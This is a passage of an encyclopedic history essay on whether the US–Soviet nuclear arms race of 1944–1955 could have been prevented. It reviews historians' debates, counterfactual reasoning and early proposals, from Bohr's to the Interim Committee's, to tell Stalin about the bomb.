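# Could the Nuclear Arms Race Have Been Prevented? The Historians' Debate over Missed Opportunities, 1944–1955

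## The first ten years of the bomb and the argument about them

The nuclear arms race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more, and more powerful, nuclear weapons. It grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and lasted as long as the Cold War. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the world held about 70,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. Many of the choices that set the course of the race came in its first ten years, between an American test in July 1945 and a Soviet one in November 1955. By then each country had shown it could wreck a large city with one bomb.

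Since the 1970s historians have disagreed over whether the nuclear arms race could have been prevented. Some believe that American leaders missed real chances to tell the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, about the bomb before using it, to make him a private offer in the autumn of 1945, to bargain harder for international control in 1946, or to propose in 1949 that neither side test a hydrogen bomb. Others, working from Soviet documents, doubt that Stalin would have accepted any limit worth having. The dispute now interests people outside history too, because some supporters of treaties on dangerous artificial intelligence cite the episode as a precedent.

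### Two kinds of bomb

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, the nucleus breaks apart and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. With enough of the right material packed closely together, the reaction runs away in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Producing these materials requires large industrial facilities, with reactors for plutonium and enrichment plants for weapon-grade uranium, which is why early schemes for international control dealt mainly with mines and factories.

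A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, puts the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at 13.5 kilotons.

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, which scientists in the 1940s called "the Super", depends on the opposite process, the fusion of light atoms, chiefly heavy forms of hydrogen. Light nuclei repel one another and merge only under enormous heat and pressure. Every hydrogen bomb therefore contains a fission bomb to supply both, so a country has to master the fission bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb.

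The difference in scale alarmed people. Fission bombs have a practical limit on their power. The largest that the United States had built by the end of 1952 had a yield of 500 kilotons, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding fuel, and the scientists who advised the American government in 1949 saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of carrying it to the target.

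They also did not know how to build one. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that when President Harry Truman ordered work on the weapon in January 1950, nobody had yet invented it, and the design American physicists had pursued since the war did not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam solved the problem in the spring of 1951, when they proposed using the radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Two-stage weapons like this are what most American experts mean by a "true" hydrogen bomb.

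The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. Andrei Sakharov, its chief inventor, called it the layer cake because it wrapped layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a fission core in a single stage. The design could not be scaled up indefinitely, and an American panel that studied the fallout classed it as an improved fission bomb. Wellerstein and Geist think national pride partly influenced that verdict. About a fifth of the device's energy came from fusion, roughly the same share as in the first American hydrogen device, and it was small enough to fit in an aircraft, unlike the American device, which weighed some 80 tons.

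Whether the layer cake is called a hydrogen bomb affects the argument over missed chances, because it determines how far behind the Soviet Union was. The gap between the two countries was about nine months if the layer cake counts, and three years if only a two-stage bomb does. The longer gap would have left much more room for American restraint. York uses the longer gap. McGeorge Bundy, who made the best-known case for a missed chance, used the shorter one and still thought there had been room.

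### The dates

| Date | Event | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico | about 20 kilotons |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima, and three days later Nagasaki | about 13.5 kilotons (Hiroshima) |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | about 20 kilotons |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that the United States will develop the hydrogen bomb | |
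| 1 November 1952 | Mike, the first American two-stage test, in the Pacific | about 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet layer-cake test | about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo, an American two-stage test with a design suited to aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage test | 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet test of 1949 came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable but, as Holloway notes, twenty months later than the target the Soviet government had set in 1946. The American monopoly lasted four years, and nearly all the proposals that historians still argue about date from that period or from the three years between its end and the Mike test.

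### Historians who see missed chances

York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wrote his article for *Scientific American* in 1975. A year earlier, the government had declassified almost all of the article's main source, the October 1949 report in which J. Robert Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme for the Super. York argued that the United States could safely have followed their advice, since its stock of fission bombs would have protected it even if the Russians had gone ahead with a Super of their own. He thought it possible but unlikely that this restraint would have led to an agreement, giving it "much less than an even chance".

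Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed*, also from 1975, covers the war years, especially Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill's rejection of advice from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted the Allies to be open with Moscow before a secret race began. In *The Winning Weapon*, Herken (1980) continued the story through the four years of the American nuclear monopoly and called the belief that the bomb would win the peace for the United States an illusion.

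Barton Bernstein, who has written mostly about motives, is more cautious. His 1989 article on whether a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb was lost has a title that ends in a question mark. Holloway adopts Bernstein's reading of Hiroshima, in which Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender and regarded any leverage over Stalin as a secondary gain. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, follows the scientists through the hydrogen bomb decisions of 1952 to 1954.

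Bundy took part in some of the events himself. He had helped Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, write his memoirs. In 1952 he was secretary of a panel on arms policy that Oppenheimer chaired, and in the 1960s he was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. A review in The New York Review of Books of his long history of nuclear decisions, *Danger and Survival* (1988), described this career and the chances that Bundy thought Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower had missed. One was Truman's failure to act on Stimson's plea in September 1945 for talks with Moscow. Oppenheimer, by Bundy's own account, became a friend and a teacher. Bundy was therefore close to two of the men whose advice he thought the country had neglected, though this does not make him wrong.

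He was also more careful than people who cite him tend to be. In his essay on the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books of 13 May 1982, he judged that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options presented to him, but complained that nobody had offered the president a third, a ban on testing the new weapon. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and near the end he wrote that he was "not prescribing a better path for history".

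Richard Rhodes has reached far more readers than any of these. *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) gives Bohr's hopes a central place, and *Dark Sun* (1995) covers the hydrogen bomb in both countries. A reviewer who had talked with Bohr at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, welcomed *Dark Sun* in the Times Higher Education (*Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*) as conclusive evidence that using the bomb had been the first step in the race. The idea of missed opportunities also persists among specialists. One contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* suggested that early openings for control may have closed because officials pushed scientists out of policymaking after the war.

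### What the Soviet papers changed

All of the earlier works had the same weakness, which Bundy admitted, because only the American decision was open to close study. For that decision he had an official history, the transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing, the diaries and memoirs of several participants and two volumes of diplomatic papers. The only source he listed that was devoted to the Soviet programme was a six-page note Holloway had published a couple of years before.

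Western students of Soviet nuclear policy had little to work from besides official speeches, opaque military writing and the American government's own figures. The most informative Soviet book was a 1967 biography of Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the bomb project. Its author, Kurchatov's deputy, emphasized his scientific intuition. Holloway, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), explained that this intuition came from intelligence reports on the Manhattan Project, which Kurchatov had been reading and could not tell his colleagues about.

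In the late 1980s the people who had built the Soviet bomb began to talk. Holloway interviewed Sakharov and Yulii Khariton, the head of weapons design, and twice visited Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. His *Stalin and the Bomb* came out in 1994, though he had wondered whether to wait for more documents. Many did appear after President Boris Yeltsin set up a declassification commission, and from 1999 a Russian documentary series published Stalin's decrees on the project. Holloway said in 2018 that the new papers would change some things in his book but not the fundamental story.

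The older argument had relied heavily on inference, and some of the inferences turned out to be wrong. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ran an article on how the Russians had got a hydrogen bomb so fast (reissued as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Klaus Fuchs, their spy at Los Alamos, had left before the Teller–Ulam idea existed, and what he knew of the earlier design was misleading, so the article argued that Moscow had another source of information on the American weapon. This was a reasonable guess from the sources then available, but Wellerstein and Geist report that the Soviet documents contradict theories of this kind, and that Soviet designers were unsure whether the American bombs used the same principle even after working out their own two-stage bomb.

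Guesses about Stalin's willingness to bargain were open to the same sort of correction. Holloway says that he shared Bohr's outlook when he began his book but no longer did when he finished it, though he still thinks Truman would have done better to speak plainly to Stalin in July 1945. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* concluded from the book that Stalin would have rejected the American control plan of 1946 even without the clause removing the veto, which his diplomats attacked most. Later historians have had Soviet records from the start. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), contend that the bomb shaped the foreign policies of both sides. The historian Yana Skorobogatov, reviewing their book, notes that they trace the first signs of the split to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill chose to keep the project secret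 from Moscow.

Access to Soviet papers does not by itself determine which side a historian takes. Rhodes had some of them too. When he interviewed the physicist Hans Bethe in September 1993, in what is now the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1993)*, he asked whether Holloway had shown Bethe the documents that the Russians had published.

The papers also have large gaps. In the autumn of 1994, Holloway reported that researchers had at least partial access to the Russian archives of the Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the central government. The Presidential Archive, which holds the top leadership's papers, was still closed to foreign scholars, a serious loss because Stalin kept nuclear decisions to a very small circle. Officials chose individual documents from it to release, and Holloway warned that a document read without the rest of its file can mislead.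 He gave the example of a memorandum to Stalin that garbled some of Bohr's answers to a Soviet physicist who visited him in November 1945.

Russian agencies have continued to release material selectively. In October 2019 the state nuclear company, Rosatom, opened the personal files of German scientists who had worked on the Soviet project, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Declassified Documents* (2019). The United States also withholds material, and in 2017 the full conclusions of the panel that studied the layer cake's fallout were still secret.

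Gaps in the evidence matter more for some of the alleged missed opportunities than for others. Holloway found Soviet foreign policy most opaque from 1949 to 1953, the last four years of Stalin's life, when an American president would have had to offer him a ban on testing the hydrogen bomb.

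## What counts as a missed opportunity

Historians disagree about the early arms race partly because they use the phrase "missed opportunity" differently. One might say there was a missed opportunity in the autumn of 1945 because Truman never made Stalin a serious offer, while another might say there wasn't because Stalin would have refused one, and both could be right about the facts.

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson (1997) gave the phrase a stricter meaning in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*. She looks for at least one arrangement that both sides preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. "Would have preferred" covers a leader who turned down a good deal, or never proposed one, because he misread the other side. She thinks this happens often, since policymakers misjudge an opponent's motives and then dismiss even his cooperative signals.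 In her book on five possible turning points in American–Soviet relations, as Menrva Books describes it, she argues that the two governments' goals were frequently compatible and that agreement should have been attainable. A historian who applies her test has to find out what each government wanted, apart from what its diplomats said in public, which is hard to do for Stalin's government.

Her definition stops at the moment of agreement. A pact that both sides want on the day they sign it can still collapse later, or leave the world worse off. A missed opportunity to limit nuclear weapons therefore has to meet four conditions:

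- The leaders could have chosen the course.
- The other side would have accepted it.
- The agreement would have lasted, or the injured side would have seen a breach in time to respond.
- The result would have been better than what happened.

Historians disagree about which options leaders could have chosen. Niall Ferguson would count only alternatives that people at the time demonstrably considered, while Paul Schroeder would add some that they failed to see. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy asks why leaders passed an option over. If a message went astray, or an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason, a historian has to change very little to imagine the other choice. If leaders neglected it because they thought its drawbacks were too great or feared the reaction at home, the historian has to imagine different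 politics as well. This distinction creates a problem for Bundy. To explain why nobody in Washington explored a test ban in 1949, his essay in The New York Review of Books listed secrecy, narrow staff work, feuds among the advisers, the mood of the Cold War and Truman's way of making decisions, and he conceded that the list might look like overkill. The more causes he lists, the harder it is to believe that one small change would have put the idea in front of the president.

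Whether the Soviets would have accepted a proposal depends on how they thought, which Americans have sometimes misjudged. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former officials and many scholars held that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had stood firmer earlier. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow writes in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that they had no evidence for this, yet it became the accepted view and influenced later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop them.

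Even an agreement that both sides accept may only delay what would have happened without it. Levy calls the later developments that return history to its original course "redirecting counterfactuals", and illustrates them with a remark by Bundy. Some accounts treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam. Bundy replied that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. An argument that a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have held therefore needs to consider what might later have ended it, such as a new war, a change of leaders or a cleverer bomb design. A ban that broke down might still have done some good, provided the side that kept it detected the breach before falling dangerously behind.

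"Better" depends on the comparison and on whose interests count. Lebow's example is the Allied victory in the First World War, which looked good from London or Washington. For Polish Jews it was a disaster if, as he believes, a German victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust. People who think nuclear weapons did good during the Cold War imagine that a great war would have broken out without them, while their critics imagine that memories of the last war would have kept the peace anyway. Even Bundy did not think that a world without hydrogen bombs would have been "an unmixed blessing", because some of these warheads could help a sober policy of deterrence.

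### Stopped, delayed, smaller or less hostile

People who say that leaders could have prevented the arms race may mean any of four things.

The strongest claim is that the United States and the Soviet Union could have *stopped* the race, so that neither built atomic bombs, or neither went on to hydrogen bombs. That would have required a permanent agreement and a permanent way of verifying it. *Delaying* the race would have required an agreement to hold for only a few years. Whether the delay was worth having depends on what leaders would have done with the time. A ban that held from 1950 to 1954, for instance, would have lasted past Stalin's death in 1953. Some historians think the two governments could have kept the race *smaller*, with fewer or less powerful weapons on each side. The race might also have been *less hostile*, with the same arsenals but less suspicion and a lower risk of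 war. That could have happened without a treaty, for example if Truman had spoken more frankly to Stalin.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A document showing that Stalin wanted the bomb no matter what would nearly rule out the idea that the race could have been stopped in 1945, but it would be little help in judging whether he might have accepted a limit on numbers or a pause in testing. Writers easily confuse these claims. Bundy himself wondered whether a verifiable agreement might have "averted or at least postponed" the danger, though averting it and postponing it are very different achievements. Anyone who cites the episode in favour of a treaty on artificial intelligence also has to say which of the four outcomes the treaty is meant to achieve.

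Lebow gives similar advice for counterfactuals in general, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. He says scholars should specify whether they mean one particular world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than the real one. A looser description fits more possible histories, so it is more likely to be true.

### Would it have worked, and should they have tried?

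An offer can be worth making even if it will probably fail, and Bundy's argument depends on this point. On the test ban, he was most troubled by the question of "why men did not even make the attempt".

The two questions also require different evidence. To judge whether an offer would have worked, a historian should use everything available, including Soviet papers that no American saw for forty years. To judge whether Truman should have made it, the historian can use only what Truman knew or could have found out, and has to weigh the chance of success against the harm of failure, including any months lost to a rival. Evidence from Soviet archives could therefore prove that Stalin would have refused an offer without proving that Truman was right not to make one.

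### Rules for judging what never happened

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", too speculative and too easily bent to suit whoever proposes them. But they are hard to avoid. Blaming the arms race on American secrecy, for example, implies that there would have been less of a race without it. So some scholars have tried to write rules for using counterfactuals.

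The best-known criteria for judging counterfactuals are the six in a 1996 volume on world politics by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin. The philosopher Virmajoki discusses each of them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). The right-hand column of the table applies them to the nuclear arms race.

| Criterion | What the scholar must do | In the atomic case |
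|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows from it | "Truman proposes a test ban in 1950 and neither side tests for five years", not "more diplomacy would have helped" |
| Logical consistency | Make the steps compatible with one another and with the change | An offer mild enough for Stalin must also be one that Congress would have tolerated |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible | A different memorandum reaches Truman, but the Soviet Union does not become a democracy |
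| Theoretical consistency | Use principles that agree with well-established theory | The story fits what scholars know about bargaining between rivals |
| Statistical consistency | Use principles that agree with known regularities | The story fits the record of how often such rivals keep agreements |
| Projectability | Test the principles on other real cases | If Stalin would accept limits that involved no inspectors, he should have done so elsewhere |

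Logical consistency causes the most trouble in practice. In Lebow's example, Richard Nixon wins the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, and bombs the missile sites in Cuba two years later. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, which makes the bombing plausible, but he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put the missiles in.

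In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), James Fearon's central requirement for a counterfactual is "cotenability", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It means that the imagined change must not bring other changes that would have altered the predicted outcome. In his view, a critic has to show that it would have done so, and cannot reject the counterfactual just because the change could never have happened. This is right for working out causes, but a missed opportunity must also have been open to the people involved. If Truman could not politically have offered Stalin a ban, he did not miss an opportunity, even if the offer might have worked.

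Fearon expected specific policy decisions to pass his test more easily than large causes such as nationalism, because records often show leaders weighing several choices. He credits Bundy's work with influencing his preference for changing as little of the real world as possible. The American side of the alleged opportunities suits this approach well, since imagining an offer to Moscow means changing one decision. Soviet acceptance is much harder to fit, because if Stalin accepts only after becoming less suspicious, or after his system becomes less secretive, the historian has also changed the Soviet Union.

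Scholars disagree about whether counterfactuals must rest on established laws. Tetlock and Belkin think they should, and worry that otherwise each school will invent "counterfactuals of convenience". Lebow objects that international relations has no generally accepted theories to supply such laws. He notes that Western students of the Soviet Union did produce convenient counterfactuals during the Cold War, and that neither the theory of an expansionist Moscow nor that of a defensive one was precise enough for evidence to refute it. Virmajoki accepts the disagreement and would have scholars map the possible pasts that each framework allows. Levy would compare rival counterfactuals using the same evidence, which seems the most useful approach here. York did something similar for the hydrogen bomb by comparing several alternative worlds. A historian who thinks Stalin would have honored a test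 ban should have to show why that is more likely than his refusing to sign, or signing and continuing the work in secret.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome find it hard to remember how unsure they once were. For example, Lebow notes that experts thought peace between Egypt and Israel and the end of the Cold War improbable beforehand, but later described both as all but inevitable.

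Hindsight can bias judgments of the nuclear case in both directions. Because the Cold War did happen, it can look certain that Stalin would have refused any deal, and every suspicious remark in his papers seems to confirm it. But we also know how large the arsenals became, and that in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere without inspectors on each other's soil. Knowing this, a ban in 1949 looks obvious to us, and only foolishness seems to have prevented it. Bundy admitted that he had reconstructed his proposal with some help from hindsight, and that ideas familiar in 1982 had not been at all clear in 1949.

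Imagining alternatives helps to correct hindsight bias, though it can overcorrect. Tetlock and Lebow asked three groups of foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group got only the question, a second also read about three points where events might have gone differently, and a third read about those points along with reasons why each alternative was plausible. The more the experts had read about alternatives, the less inevitable the course of the crisis seemed. But the method relies on a second bias, because people overrate the likelihood of anything they can picture vividly. In an earlier experiment, people who read invented life stories of patients after therapy judged those futures more likely, even when the researchers told them the stories were hypothetical. A moving account of Bohr's hopes may likewise raise a reader's estimate of the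 chances of preventing the arms race without adding any evidence about Stalin.

### Multiplying the odds

A lasting agreement could have been very unlikely even if no single step towards it was hopeless. Suppose, for illustration only, that there was a 0.4 chance that Washington would have been willing to make an offer, a 0.2 chance that Moscow would have accepted it, and a 0.5 chance that the agreement would then have lasted. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

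If the goal is delay, the agreement has to survive for only a few years, so the last figure might rise to 0.9. Moscow might also accept a short pause more readily than a permanent ban.

| Goal (illustrative odds) | Washington offers | Moscow accepts, given the offer | It holds long enough, given acceptance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the race | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Delay it, with the same offer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.2% |
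| Delay it, with an easier offer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.4% |

The words "given the offer" and "given acceptance" are essential because each chance must be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. Oppenheimer warned in the autumn of 1949 that any plan less binding than the existing American one would stir too much dissent inside the government. Strict terms were more likely to win approval in Washington but less likely to be accepted in Moscow. Suppose that a strict offer had a 0.4 chance of leaving Washington and a 0.05 chance of acceptance, while a loose one had chances of 0.1 and 0.3. The strict offer would then have succeeded in both capitals 2 per cent of the time and the loose one 3 per cent. Multiplying the better figure from each capital gives 12 per cent, which is wrong because neither offer had both chances. Likewise, the chance of Soviet compliance must be estimated for a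 Stalin who had signed. He might have been more inclined to keep his word than the Stalin we know, or he might have signed because he saw a way to cheat.

A sceptic can make almost any missed opportunity look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Lebow works through a fanciful counterfactual in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and his later style spares Europe the world wars. He finds that five steps, each with even odds, have a combined probability of only 0.03. He adds that a low figure does not make the actual course of events inevitable, because any detailed history, including the one that took place, would have looked improbable in advance.

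Several small chances also add up to less when they all depend on the same person. Four opportunities at 4 per cent each would give about a 15 per cent chance that at least one succeeded if they were independent. These were not, because Stalin would have had to agree each time, and whatever made him refuse in 1945 would probably have made him refuse in 1946.

The arithmetic also shows why a historian can think an offer would probably have failed and still blame Truman for not making it. With a 4 per cent chance of success, an offer is worth making if success would do more than 24 times as much good as failure would do harm. At 14.4 per cent, the ratio falls to about six. Either ratio is easy to meet for someone who thinks that a refusal would have meant a few awkward weeks for the United States and that hydrogen bombs put whole countries at risk, but not for someone who thinks Stalin would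 have used the talks to catch up.

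## Proposals to tell Stalin before Hiroshima

The least demanding proposal was to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. This required no treaty and would have revealed no technical secrets. Between the summer of 1944 and the summer of 1945, several people with access to Roosevelt or Truman recommended some version of it. Bohr was the first of them and expected the most from it.

### Bohr's argument

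Bohr had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of the atom. In the autumn of 1943 he escaped from occupied Denmark to England, where the British government told him about the joint project with the United States. He spent much of the rest of the war trying to persuade the two governments to raise the subject with their allies. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, later published long extracts from the memoranda he had written in July 1944 and March 1945. The argument in them has three premises:

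- The secret will not keep, because other industrial countries can make the bomb too.
- If the United States and Britain stay silent until the bomb is finished, the Soviet Union will take any later approach as a threat, and a race will follow.
- If they speak early, the danger can bring the allies together, since each has more to gain from common security than from a temporary lead.

Bohr thought the secret would not last because the Manhattan Project, though huge, had turned out "far smaller than might have been anticipated", and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive materials. By March 1945 he expected that any country with great industrial resources might soon be able to do the same.

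He worried that delay would change how Moscow saw an offer. While the weapon was unfinished, the Americans could make one "in a spirit of friendly advice". Once their preparations were far advanced, the same offer would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", and no great nation would give in to that.

Bohr thought that to prevent an arms race prepared in secret, states would have to open their science, industry and military preparations to one another. No government would normally consider this, but he thought they might agree if each received in return a guarantee against a danger that none had faced before. He also saw the offer as a way to test the allies' sincerity, which they could judge only by discussing what each would concede. He believed that agreement on a new problem might make older quarrels easier to settle.

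Bohr proposed starting with a small step. In the opening talks, the governments would only ask how each partner would act if the known advances in physics led to something that called for exceptional measures. Scientists who had worked together before the war could make contact without committing anyone. Eventually, Bohr wanted international control of every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, and a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date.

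Bohr wanted Stalin to be told early because he expected the wartime alliance to break down. According to a recollection of him in The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists, including Kapitza and Landau, and knew enough about the country to be sure that the alliance would not survive the peace as things stood.

### The Hyde Park agreement

Bohr met Churchill in May 1944. On 22 May he followed up with a letter (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*) that reported on the scientific side of the project and warned that the new weapon would change relations between countries. The letter did not persuade Churchill.

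Roosevelt received Bohr in August at the insistence of Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice in whom Bohr had confided. Bohr remembered a long conversation, but Roosevelt spoke of a short one, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), notes on a 22 September White House meeting by Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science. Bohr wrote to the president again on 7 September. A Soviet physics journal published a translation decades later as *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (1944), and its editors presented the letter as a protest against an Anglo-American monopoly.

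Less than two weeks after that letter, Roosevelt and Churchill met at the president's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short agreement on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb. In the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project "with a view to an international agreement regarding its control and use". They ordered the utmost secrecy, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, and promised to keep collaborating after the war. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

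Roosevelt did not show the agreement to any of his advisers, according to the Energy Department history published by its scientific information office, OSTI. After he died in April 1945, responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph. Churchill sent it with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The date is uncertain because the typed copy has 18 September and a marginal note corrects it to the 19th.

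Bohr's idea had also become badly garbled within the government. At the White House meeting, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell described Bohr's visit to the prime minister, and Bush recorded Bohr as wanting to disclose the project at once, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and the United States keep the peace afterwards by controlling it. Bohr wanted close to the opposite. Roosevelt and Churchill had turned down a proposal to inform "the world", but Bohr had urged a private approach to allied governments. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes early atomic policy as "muddling through", which fits September 1944 well.

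The evidence suggests that a clearer explanation would not have changed the outcome. The two leaders singled out the Russians in the paragraph on Bohr, so they must have known that his proposal concerned them. Roosevelt told the White House meeting that he favoured complete exchange with the British after the war, and apparently wanted the two countries to use the bomb jointly or not at all. The people responsible for secrecy did not share his alarm about Bohr. Bush reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), published by Atomic Archive, that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had agreed the day after the meeting that there was little danger of Bohr's being indiscreet. Roosevelt would have needed a different view of Britain, of secrecy and of the bomb's value after the war to accept Bohr's plan, which is a large change by the stricter tests for counterfactuals.

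### What Bush and Conant wanted

Bush left the White House worried that too close a partnership with Britain, arranged without regard to the rest of the world, could lead to a very undesirable relationship with Russia. He could not say so in front of Cherwell. Three days later he told James Conant, the president of Harvard and his closest colleague on the project, that he was "appalled" because Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through" (second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*).

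Bush and Conant had already approached Stimson on 19 September, and on 30 September they gave him a longer memorandum. Its main concerns included hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). They thought that another country could catch up in three or four years. They proposed international inspection and "free interchange of scientific information" (quoted in Turchetti), which they called a great step towards removing some of the dangers to civilization. Sherwin and James Hershberg, Conant's biographer, believe that Bush and Conant wrote the memorandum to talk senior officials out of Roosevelt's "cavalier" faith in a lasting monopoly.

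This resembles Bohr's plan, but the timing is different. Bush had told Roosevelt that he favoured full disclosure of almost all aspects of the project when the war ended or the bomb "became used". Bohr thought that by then the offer would look like blackmail. Bush and Conant relied less on winning Soviet trust and more on inspectors and the fact that the American lead would be short. According to OSTI, their memorandum never reached Roosevelt.

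### The Interim Committee changes its mind

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the bomb. On 25 April Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing, which lasted no more than 45 minutes. Stimson brought three pages, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, in which he warned that the United States could not expect to be the only country with the bomb indefinitely. He then set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise on using the bomb and on what should follow.

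On 31 May the committee discussed whether to inform the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer, one of its scientific advisers, wanted a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, opposed telling Stalin. Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum interview that Byrnes did so because he thought the bomb would let the United States put political pressure on the Soviet Union. The committee decided to keep quiet for the time being.

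Stimson was moving between the two positions. In mid-May he had called the bomb a "royal straight flush" in dealings with Moscow. On 6 June, Burr notes, he and Truman agreed to inform the Soviets only after a successful test, and to make any atomic partnership depend on concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Bohr had warned against this approach ten weeks earlier.

A committee of Chicago scientists who had worked on plutonium production, led by the physicist James Franck, was mainly concerned with how the United States should first use the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against a surprise attack on Japan because it would make international control much harder to achieve. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. They expected the arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the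 United States first showed that it had the bomb. Unlike Bohr, who hoped to prevent the race through early talks, the committee was prepared to settle for delaying it by keeping the bomb hidden. If a race was inevitable, they wrote, "we have all reason to delay its beginning as long as possible" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011), so as to lengthen the American lead.

Oppenheimer and three other physicists, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, answered on 16 June. They rejected the demonstration and recommended early military use. Yet the Science Panel (1945) wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China, before the bomb was used, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, and to ask for suggestions on how the countries could cooperate. Scientists on both sides of the dispute over bombing Japan therefore supported telling Stalin first.

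On 21 June the Interim Committee changed its mind and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at their coming conference with Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin. Its members thought that postwar cooperation on atomic energy would need Soviet confidence. According to Holloway, Byrnes was still not in favour.

### What Truman said at Potsdam

On 4 July Stimson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their atomic partnership, what Truman might say to Stalin. If Truman found real frankness on other matters, he could tell Stalin that the United States was working on atomic fission for war, had made good progress, and would soon try to use a weapon, though it might fail. If it succeeded, the three powers would need to discuss how to handle the discovery "in the interests of world peace". If Stalin asked for details, Truman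 could say he was not ready to go further.

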